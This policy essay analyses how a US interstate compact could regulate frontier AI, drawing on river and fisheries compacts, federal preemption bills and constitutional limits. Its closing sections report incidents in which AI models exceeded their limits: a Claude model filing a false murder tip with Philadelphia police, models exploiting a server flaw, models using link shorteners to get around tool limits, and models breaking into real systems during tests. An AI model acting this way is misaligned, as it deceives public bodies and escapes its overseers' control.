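The river commission can also order a polluter to stop, after an investigation and a hearing, and can sue in its own name to enforce the order. Where a member's law sets no penalty, the Delaware River Basin Commission's *Delaware River Basin Compact* lets a court impose a fine of between $50 and $1,000 per offence for each day. These fines are a much weaker power and would barely affect a frontier developer, so drafters of an AI compact should let its commission update the amounts.

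### Eleven years to a fracking ban

The commission's most disputed rule concerns high-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump large amounts of water, sand and chemicals into rock to release gas. The commission imposed a moratorium in 2010. Its 2011 draft rules would have allowed fracking, but it later voted three to one to draft a ban instead, with the federal member opposed (Penn State Center for Agricultural and Shale Law's *Delaware River Basin Commission Finalizes Regulations* (2021)).

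On 25 February 2021, all four states voted for the final ban on fracking. The federal member abstained, saying there had been no time to coordinate with the new Biden administration, according to PA Environment Digest (2021). The commission had found that fracking elsewhere had harmed water despite regulation and the industry's best practices (Delaware River Basin Commission (2021)).

The process took more than a decade, and companies could not frack in the basin while they waited because projects needed approval before they could begin. The delay therefore helped the regulator, unlike the delay in the dispute over Metro's records, which helped the operator. AI developers would fear a similar wait, so an AI compact that required approval before release should set a deadline for each decision.

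Most of the ban's cost falls on Pennsylvania, the country's second-largest gas producer. New Jersey and Delaware have no gas reserves, and New York banned fracking under its own law in 2014. In a 2021 lawsuit, a group of Republican state senators from Pennsylvania claimed that the gas under the state's part of the basin was worth $40 billion, according to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Ban in the Delaware River Basin Survives a Republican Challenge*. Pennsylvania's governor supported the ban, but the other three states had enough votes to adopt it without him. On an AI commission, California could likewise bear most of the cost of a rule that other states had the votes to adopt without it.

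The ban has survived one legal challenge from legislators and municipalities, according to *Steven Miano Quoted on Congressional Effort* from Hangley Aronchick, a law firm that helped defend the ban. Campaigners quoted in PA Environment Digest's *Organizations Defend Delaware River Basin Commission Shale Gas Fracking Ban* (2026) say opponents have also brought a lawsuit in New York.

Congress may be the bigger threat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DRILL Now Act* (2025), a bill from Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, would stop the river commission from enforcing any fracking rule not based on the authority of the state concerned. In July 2026, Perry offered similar wording as an amendment to a water projects bill, but the committee did not consider it. He has also proposed barring federal funds for enforcing the ban, most recently in June (Perry (2026), in *Amendment to H.R.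 9022, as Reported*). The ban was still in force in September.

Steven Miano, an environmental lawyer at Hangley Aronchick, told Inside Climate News that there was still a legitimate argument that Congress could not take this authority away. The compact's text makes that argument difficult, because Section 1.4 preserves all of Congress's power over interstate commerce and recognises its right to revise the terms on which the United States remains a member. Congress can very likely pass a law that the compact's commission has to obey, though it probably cannot rewrite what the four states promised one another.

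### What the United States gave up and kept

The federal government accepted a single vote, equal to Delaware's, on a commission that can regulate private companies even when the federal member objects. It also agreed to consult the commission when planning projects that affect the basin's water. The compact's text bars federal agencies from spending money on such a project until the commission includes it in the comprehensive plan.

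Congress withdrew much of this through the conditions it attached to its consent. Federal agencies must avoid conflict with the plan only where the federal member has agreed to it. That member serves at the President's pleasure and is presumed to agree to a change in the plan unless he or she objects within 60 days. The member can withdraw that agreement every six years. The President can also suspend any part of the plan as it applies to federal agencies by issuing an executive order finding that the national interest requires it. Congress kept the right to alter or repeal its consent.

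As a result, a gas company must obey a rule that the federal member opposed, but a federal agency may not have to. Congress would almost certainly want the same arrangement for AI. A joint commission might then be able to keep a model off the commercial market but not stop the armed forces from using it.

### A federal penalty behind state AI rules

An AI law modeled on the fisheries compact would leave rulemaking to the compact commission and enforcement to the states. The commission might require every member to adopt a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a minimum standard for model evaluations. If a state's legislature refused, the commission would refer the state to the Secretary of Commerce.

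The penalty is harder to design. A fishery closure applies in the defaulting state's own waters, where the fishing takes place. A ban on frontier models in that state would punish its residents and every developer that sells to them, including those that already follow the commission's standards. A ban on releases by developers with headquarters there would be better targeted, but a developer could move its headquarters. Congress could instead withhold grants, as it did to get an overseer for Metrorail.

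A better option might be to apply the commission's standards directly, as federal law, to developers in any state that failed to adopt them. Developers would gain nothing from persuading a legislature not to adopt the standards, and no one would lose access to a model because of a dispute between governments. However, the Secretary would need staff to enforce the standards. A fishery closure largely avoids that need because it stops the activity altogether.

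This approach suits incident reporting best. An official can easily check whether a state has adopted a reporting deadline, much as Ross could check whether Virginia had adopted the cap. The approach would work less well for decisions about individual AI models, because the finding, referral and moratorium can together take more than seven months.

### When the administration is hostile

One objection to both models is that a President who opposes AI regulation would make the federal backing worthless. This objection is strong against the fisheries model, because a Secretary can defeat the commission by finding its rule unnecessary, and the flounder case shows how easily that can happen. The states would keep any rules they had already passed, but the commission could no longer threaten a defaulting state and could only give advice.

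Still, the Secretary who refused to act against New Jersey in 2017 acted against Virginia in 2019, under the same President. The local politics differed: New Jersey's governor had lobbied against the penalty, while Virginia's had asked for it. An administration may back a commission in some cases and not in others. That is better than no backing, but it leaves states unable to predict whether a breach will have consequences.

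Congress could narrow the Secretary's discretion by making the penalty automatic unless the Secretary rejected the commission's finding within 30 days and published technical reasons, which the other states could challenge in court. It could also remove the requirement that a measure be necessary, so that the Secretary would decide only whether the state had adopted it. But members of Congress from states with large AI companies would have strong reason to keep that requirement.

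The Delaware model is better able to withstand federal opposition. A hostile federal member has only one vote in five, and the commission voted to draft the fracking ban despite that member's opposition. Leaving the federal seat empty would not stop the commission either, because three governors can still act. To overturn a rule that the states support, opponents generally have to win in court or get a bill through Congress. Perry's attempts show that getting a bill through is difficult even with the President calling for more drilling.

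The federal member has one important veto, because the Delaware commission must agree unanimously on how to divide the part of its operating budget that its other income does not cover. A hostile administration could hold up that decision or decline to pay its share. An AI commission funded by fees from developers, as the insurance commission is by fees from insurers, would be much less exposed.

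The harder problem is getting such a commission started. The United States can join a compact only if Congress passes a law, which the President can veto, and some bills now in Congress would displace state AI rules. The fisheries model also needs an act of Congress, and then a Secretary willing to act each time a state defaults. States that cannot get either form of federal backing could write a compact that works with state members alone and reserves a seat for the federal government. Until Congress consented, the commission would face the legal risks that *U.S. Steel* and *Wertz* left open. It could begin with incident reports and shared testing, and leave binding orders until the federal government joined.

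## Federal bills and lawsuits: what Washington would allow

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress stops states from regulating frontier developers, whether separately or through a compact. The President has ordered lawsuits against state AI laws, and members of Congress have proposed several bills that would override some of those laws. The newest bills would leave stronger state rules in place.

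### The President's order and its litigation task force

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light national regulation. The two main arguments suggested in the order were that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that make developers disclose or report information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure and reporting, so that instruction could easily cover them.

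The order cannot displace a state law by itself. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. The order called for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones. But the Supreme Court held in 1986, in a case about telephone companies, that the FCC cannot preempt state law where Congress has given it no power to act. The FCC's authority over how a company tests an AI model is doubtful at best.

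The order also threatened that states with onerous AI laws could lose part of their federal broadband grants. Congress may attach conditions to grants, as Justice O'Connor wrote in the radioactive waste case, but a President generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorise. Even an unlawful threat might deter a small state, which would be risking broadband money to regulate companies based elsewhere.

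The Justice Department's task force could claim that a compact needed Congress's consent, in addition to the arguments it has against three matching laws. That claim failed against California's carbon market, but a commission that issued binding orders would be easier to challenge.

### Federal testing before release

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing models, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Under the framework, some frontier developers share models with the federal government before public release so that officials can assess them for national security and cybersecurity risks.

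The arrangement seems to have become less voluntary since then. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a Senate bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

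An administration that vets models before release will find it harder to argue that testing them is an unreasonable burden. It might also resent a commission that rejected a model federal officials had cleared. Informal clearance does not preempt state law, and even formal approval does not always do so. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug company under state law over a label that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Unless Congress made federal clearance final, an AI commission could probably apply a stricter standard.

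### What the bills would do to state law

Congress rejected a very broad form of preemption in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals have been narrower, and they differ a good deal in what they would leave for a compact to regulate.

| Proposal | What happens to state law | Likely effect on an AI compact without consent |
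|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft (June 2026) | States may not specifically regulate model development for three years | Blocks rules on training; rules on offering a model might survive |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July) | States may not impose new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting | Blocks compulsory evaluations, incident reports and licences |
| Senate draft (reported in September) | Overrides state AI laws, in wording not yet published by mid-September | Unclear, but probably severe |
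| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Preempts some state AI laws, in wording the company has said it will revise | Depends on the revision |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act (November and December) | States may keep stronger rules | Leaves room for duties stricter than the federal ones |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois by turning their main duties into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. States could still regulate what companies do with a deployed model, including how they distribute and offer it.

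Compact drafters could use that exception. A duty to test a model during training regulates its development, so the draft would preempt it. A ban on offering untested models to a state's residents looks more like regulation of the offer. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the line to be hard to draw when a law requires changes to a model before release. A court might well decide that requiring a licence to release a model in effect regulates its development.

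The preemption would end after three years. The draft's transparency and auditing duties would end then too, according to law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress then did nothing, developers would have no such duties until states acted again. States could spend the three years drafting a compact, but they probably couldn't enact it before the preemption ended, because it bars them from establishing laws as well as enforcing them.

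### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the distinction between developing a model and deploying one. Instead, it bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The clause has no expiry date.

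This wording would block all three duties an AI compact might impose. The part on auditing covers any requirement that a developer obtain approval to release a model, that is, a licence. It also covers requirements to give outside evaluators access to a model or its weights. The part on incident reporting covers reports to any "governmental entity", which would almost certainly include a compact commission.

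The word "new" is ambiguous. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently thought it covered existing laws. A court that looked only at the text might instead exempt duties that existed before the bill passed. That reading would protect California's law but not a compact enacted afterwards, unless the compact only repeated duties its members already imposed.

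States could still cooperate in some ways under the bill. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and audits, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Several could share a team to analyse the reports. They might learn more than they do under the state laws, because the bill requires developers to report any loss of control over a model, even if no one is hurt. The hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent would fit that definition much more easily than the state laws' definitions.

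The bill also lets states set rules for their own purchases of AI. Members of a compact could agree to buy only models that had passed a joint evaluation. States are large customers, so this would give developers a commercial incentive to take part, but it would not be a binding duty because a developer could refuse the evaluation and lose the state contracts.

The bill's effect on state orders to stop a dangerous model is the least certain. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90. Federal officials could restrict a model on that ground only in this way. State stop orders are not on the list of three subjects, so a compact's commission could argue that it might still issue them. The developer would reply that Congress had set careful conditions for stopping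 a model and that a state order without those conditions would undermine them. The developer would have the better argument if the commission had stopped the model for failing a test that the bill no longer let states require.

Preemption also made the bill harder to pass. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the preemption of state safeguards controversial in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Some Republicans objected as well. Representative Chip Roy of Texas rejected preemption outright, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

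### From overriding the states to a federal minimum

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on these terms. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year but expected its passage to be difficult.

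Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would preempt some state AI laws. The federal government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

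*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. A compact commission could make up for the high federal threshold if the rewritten clause let states keep the power to block models on weaker evidence, but nobody could if states lost that power.

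Since then, the bills have moved in the states' favour. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The three representatives released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

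Hashim and his co-authors count two other serious bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring federal approval before an advanced model is released.

A federal minimum works better for duties whose strictness is easy to compare. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is plainly stronger than a 15-day one. A commission's evaluation is harder to compare with a federal evaluation that uses different tests, and a developer could argue that it is different rather than stronger. A compact would be easier to defend if its commission accepted the federal results and then required further tests.

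None of these bills will become law quickly. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). That probably makes sweeping preemption less likely, though Trahan, a Democrat, backed it twice in 2026. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

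### Cantaloupes, pigs and burdens on commerce

Until Congress acts, the main limit on state AI rules is the dormant Commerce Clause, a court-made doctrine barring states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce. Courts almost always strike down laws that favour local businesses over outsiders. An AI compact that charged higher fees to developers from non-member states, or exempted member states' companies from evaluation, would very likely fail.

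When a state law treats everyone alike, courts weigh its burden on commerce against its local benefits. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), such a law is valid unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The case involved a company that grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California. An Arizona official ordered it to pack them in Arizona, so that the boxes would show where such good melons came from. The company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Arizona because a better reputation for the state's melons did not justify the plant.

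*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere had to pay for most of the new pens. They argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business beyond its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule.

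Five justices voted to dismiss the farmers' case, but they split on the *Pike* test. Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan kept the balancing test but thought the farmers had not alleged a substantial burden. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others would have let the case continue. The test therefore survives, and a developer with good evidence of its costs could still use it.

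An AI compact would start with a stronger case than California had, because its purpose would be to protect residents from physical harm, which courts have long treated as a state's business. A developer would do better to dispute that the rule provides this protection, by showing that the required evaluation did not reliably find dangerous models. Uncertainty in AI testing would therefore weaken the compact's legal defense.

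A compact would also burden developers less than the same states acting separately. If ten states each required their own evaluation, a developer might have to prepare the same model for ten sets of tests, instead of preparing it once for a single commission.

The compact's reach still matters, because in *Ross* the Court distinguished California's pork rule from a law that directly regulates out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A commission that barred a developer from offering a model to residents of member states would be acting much like California when it barred shops from selling certain pork. It would be much harder to defend in court an order to stop training a model in Texas if Texas was not a member and nobody in the member states could use the model.

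This leaves a gap, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. Arizona's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing environments is about that kind of risk. Drafters could require any developer that sells a model in the member states to secure its unreleased models too. That would give the compact a connection to the company, though a court might still find that it went too far.

### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

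The executive order's other complaint was about compelled speech. Courts often apply their strictest test to laws that make a company publish something, but they are more lenient when the law requires only facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a company to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

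Developers could rely on two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. The court held that the law probably forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk.

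A developer could say that a published risk assessment likewise forces it to give an opinion on whether its product might help kill people. The states could answer that people can measure a model's hacking ability, whereas defining hate speech is a political judgment. That answer is persuasive for test results but weaker for a company's overall verdict on how likely a catastrophe is, because two honest experts could read the same results differently.

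Incident reporting is the least likely of the three duties to be struck down. The reports describe events, and developers send them confidentially to a regulator. Airlines, drug companies and nuclear plants file comparable reports, so a ruling against incident reporting would threaten much ordinary regulation.

Evaluations by the commission's own staff should also be fairly safe, because the developer provides access and the commission writes the report. The risk grows if the compact makes the developer publish its own conclusions.

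Licensing raises a different problem because courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require the government's permission before someone publishes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The waterfront compact instead made applicants prove that they deserved a licence. An AI commission that copied it could lose in court if judges treated releasing a model as speech.

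Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models and their output as speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects computer source code. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download would have the best claim to protection, since it distributes a file much as a programmer distributes code. A company that rents out access to a model looks more like the seller of a service.

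A developer or trade association is more likely than the Justice Department to claim that California's law unlawfully compels speech. The federal FRONTIER Act would also make developers publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, so a ruling against California on that ground could lead courts to strike down the federal requirements too.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single national rule argue partly on democratic grounds. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, says that a state that sets the terms for AI development is choosing for people who can't vote there. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says that states should police harmful uses of AI and leave the rules for building models to Congress. It worries most about start-ups, which have fewer lawyers to handle conflicting state rules.

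Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, made the economic version of the argument in a draft federal statute. The draft declares that a growing patchwork of state and local rules burdens interstate commerce, slows innovation and "fragments safety practices". It would let states keep their powers over how people use and deploy AI. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan credit the states with serious work but say AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

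The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good as written. In exchange for the states' powers, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI, which Trahan's office says now gets $15 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, while the states would lose their powers at once.

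Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption under certain conditions. It wants the government to supply independent assurance at first, because a private market of trustworthy evaluators does not yet exist. This lack is also a reason for a compact to employ its own evaluators if Congress provides none.

The argument about start-ups is weak when applied to the duties an AI compact would impose, because the heavier state duties already exempt smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its strictest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. The complaint about conflicting rules is fairer. A compact would reduce conflicts among its members, but not between members and non-members.

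Frazier's objection is harder to answer. If states with a third of the country's population refused to license a model, the developer might withhold it everywhere, and people in other states would have had no say. But those people also bear the risk when a state or the federal government allows the release of an unsafe model. The objection supports an enforced national rule, but it is a much weaker reason to stop the states from acting while Congress has no rule.

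### What consent would change

If Congress consented to an AI compact, the dormant Commerce Clause would mostly stop being an obstacle. The doctrine protects Congress's power over interstate commerce, so Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise violate it. For example, Congress let members of approved radioactive waste compacts turn away waste from states outside the compact, which courts would otherwise have struck down as discrimination.

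However, the Supreme Court said in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) that Congress's intention to permit such burdens on interstate commerce must be "unmistakably clear". A consent law that only approved the compact might let developers dispute a particular fee or order. The law should say that the commission may require evaluations, collect incident reports, charge developers fees and keep unlicensed models off the market in member states.

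Consent would also protect the compact from earlier federal laws. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act in 2027 and then consented to an AI compact in 2028, the compact would be federal law too, and courts generally follow the later of two conflicting federal laws. But courts are reluctant to find that one statute has implicitly repealed part of another, so Congress should state in the consent law that the compact applies despite the earlier ban.

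If Congress instead consented to the compact in 2027 and banned state AI rules in 2028, the compact would be vulnerable. Its supporters could argue that the ban covered only state law and that an approved compact is also federal law. That argument might work against a vaguely worded ban, but it would fail if the ban named the compact, because no Congress can stop a later one from changing federal law.

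The First Amendment would limit the compact even if Congress consented to it, because Congress cannot authorize states to do what the Constitution forbids Congress itself to do. If a court found that a duty to publish risk assessments unlawfully compelled speech, congressional consent would not save it. Drafters would have to address this in the compact's text by asking for test results and confidential reports instead of published opinions, and by making the commission justify a refusal quickly in court.

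Without Congress's consent, the compact would have no defence against a federal preemption law. The member states' promises to one another would not help, since a contract cannot oblige a state to enforce a rule that federal law has made void. Joint staff, shared purchasing standards and confidentiality agreements could continue if the compact had a clause separating them from the duties it imposes on developers.

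A federal minimum that left stronger state laws in place would remove most of that danger, but it would not give states Congress's consent to act together through a commission. Under *U.S. Steel*, the states might not need that consent, but a commission that issued binding orders would face years of litigation over the question. Congress could avoid this by including advance consent to such compacts in whichever AI bill it passes. It gave advance consent to crime-control compacts in 1934.

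## How an AI compact would handle evaluations, incident reports and licences

A compact commission's power over companies has depended heavily on whether Congress approved the compact. The table compares the six cases. It lists the fisheries and river compacts separately because the federal government supports them differently.

| Compact | Consent of Congress | Power over companies | Exit | Remedies | Federal support |
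|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Tax Compact | No | Audits at a state's request; needs a court order for documents | Repeal at any time | None against a member that changes its own law | None |
| Insurance compact | Disputed | Approves or rejects policies, but insurers can file with states instead | Repeal; members can also opt out of single standards | Subpoenas; withdrawal of approval after a hearing | None |
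| Metrorail safety compact | Yes | Inspects, fines and orders trains out of service | A member that left would still need a certified overseer | Orders that stay in force during appeals | Grants, and penalties for having no overseer |
| Waterfront compact | Yes | Licensed stevedores | Text silent; New Jersey left in 2023 | Suspension or loss of a licence | None beyond consent |
| Radioactive waste compacts | Yes | Little; a host state's own agencies licensed the site | At once (Southeast) or after five years (Central) | Court damages where the text set a clear duty | Deadlines, surcharges and the right to refuse outside waste |
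| Atlantic fisheries compact | Yes | None directly; members write the rules | Six months' notice | Federal closure of a state's fishery | The Secretary of Commerce can enforce the plans |
| Delaware River compact | Yes | Approves or refuses projects; can order polluters to stop | No state can end it alone for 100 years | Court orders and small daily fines | One vote in five |

The commissions for Metrorail, the waterfront and the Delaware River could each block something an operator wanted to do. Congress had approved all three compacts, and the member legislatures had voted on this power because it was in each compact's text. Each commission also controlled a place the operator needed. A stevedore that disliked its licence terms, for example, could not unload New York's ships outside the port. The insurance commission controls no such place, and an insurer that dislikes its decisions can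 still apply to each state separately.

Drafters of an AI compact can write the power into the text and ask Congress to approve it. But a model isn't tied to a physical location like a pier or a river, so the compact needs another source of leverage over developers, and the obvious one is access to customers.

### Proposals so far

No state legislature appears to have introduced a compact on frontier AI by early December 2026, and legal scholars do not seem to have drafted one. The nearest academic proposal is Shanske's *Interstate Compacts and Interstate Organizations as Mitigation Strategy*, which makes a general case for a robust system of compacts while the federal government is contracting. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms*, a study of how the states and Washington share power over AI, treats cooperation mainly as something for Congress or the President to design. The Regulatory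 Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* uses "compact" loosely, to mean that Washington would handle national security and states would keep matters such as data centres' use of water and electricity.

The most likely reason for the gap is that states got similar laws without a compact. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* treats the state laws as models for Congress to adopt nationally, which would leave little for a joint state body to do. Politics is also an obstacle, since CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Incident reporting is fairly close to industry practice because several developers already publish accounts of their models' misbehaviour. State licensing is not, and three legislatures probably wouldn't pass the same licensing text unless something alarming happened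 first.

### A draft for California, New York and Illinois

The three states with frontier safety laws could base a compact's scope on Illinois's disclosure-statement rule. The Illinois General Assembly applied that rule to any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". A compact could apply the same wording to each member state and attach its own duties. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so the wording covers free downloads as well as paid subscriptions.

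The word "develop" extends the compact to models that nobody outside the company can use yet. A company whose researchers work in San Francisco while its computers run in Texas arguably develops its models partly in California. Courts would more readily accept a rule about what the company offers to a state's residents. The compact should therefore list developing and offering as separate grounds for jurisdiction, so that one still applies if a court strikes down the other.

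Illinois's wording applies only to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models. A hosting company in Chicago could download a foreign developer's model and rent it out without being covered, because it trains nothing. The compact could close this gap by forbidding any business in a member state from offering a frontier model whose developer has not met its duties.

The commission's powers should start in two stages. Once a third state joined, the commission could collect incident reports, test models at a member's request and recommend standards, powers roughly like those of the tax compact's commission. An article on binding orders and licences would take effect only if Congress consented. The states would have a working commission while they waited, and *U.S. Steel* would allow most of its work without that consent.

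Until Congress consented, each member would have to adopt the commission's standards under its own law. New York could probably move fastest. Its new office can issue rules, assess fees and enforce the law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. California's legislature would probably have to act, because SB 53 lets the state's emergency office make regulations only to designate equivalent federal standards.

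Each of the three member states would have one vote, and two votes would adopt a recommendation. Equal voting is tolerable with so few members. If 20 more states joined, California would have one vote in 23, and the compact would need an arrangement like that of the insurance commission, which reserves committee seats for its largest members.

Developers would pay for the commission, as they will for the programmes in New York and Illinois. Illinois's statute doesn't specify whether companies pay equal shares or shares based on revenue. If eight developers split a $30 million budget equally, each would pay $3.75 million, which is 0.75 percent of revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Shares based on revenue would be fairer, but they would give the biggest companies the strongest grievance against the commission.

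The compact's confidentiality rules could start from California's law, which requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they pass on an incident report. The compact could apply that test in every member state, name the commission as a lawful recipient in all three states and exempt the commission's copies from every member's public records law.

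Appeals would matter little before consent, because the commission would issue no orders. A developer could challenge a demand for documents in the courts of the state that had requested the test. After consent, the compact could send every challenge to one named federal appeals court and keep emergency orders in force during review.

The rules for leaving could also depend on whether Congress has consented. Before consent, a member could leave at any time by repealing the compact, which keeps the feature Justice Powell relied on. After consent, it would have to give a year's notice.

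### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police later found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

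Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip. Two days later the company described this kind of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which says the cases had minimal real-world effect. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

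State law almost certainly did not require any of these notices. Only California's law was in force, and the tip fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Nobody died or was injured, nobody took the model's weights, and no catastrophe followed. The model did mislead the police, but the fourth kind involves a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls.

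The model may also fall outside the law. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, and it is not publicly known whether this model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold.

Word of even a reportable incident might not have reached Philadelphia. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that took two months to notice one could still report it on time. The report goes to the state's emergency office, and a city police force in Pennsylvania is not among the bodies that may receive a copy. California does require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, but only if it meets the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

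The New York and Illinois laws would not have helped even if they had been in force, because they use the same definition. A shared office enforcing that definition would not have learned about the tip either, so the compact would have to change what developers report.

A compact could require a developer to report any case in which its model takes an unauthorised action on somebody else's system or submits false information to a public body. This should apply to every model a large developer runs, including small ones, because a small model can file a false police report as easily as a large one.

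A broad reporting rule could, however, overwhelm the commission with minor incidents. Anthropic's October report covers models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and others that used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. The commission would want to hear about the server incident quickly but could wait for a report on the link shorteners. California and Illinois already require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The compact could add a list of minor incidents to that filing and keep the 72-hour deadline for serious ones.

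Developers also have to find the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged ones, and found nothing else as serious.

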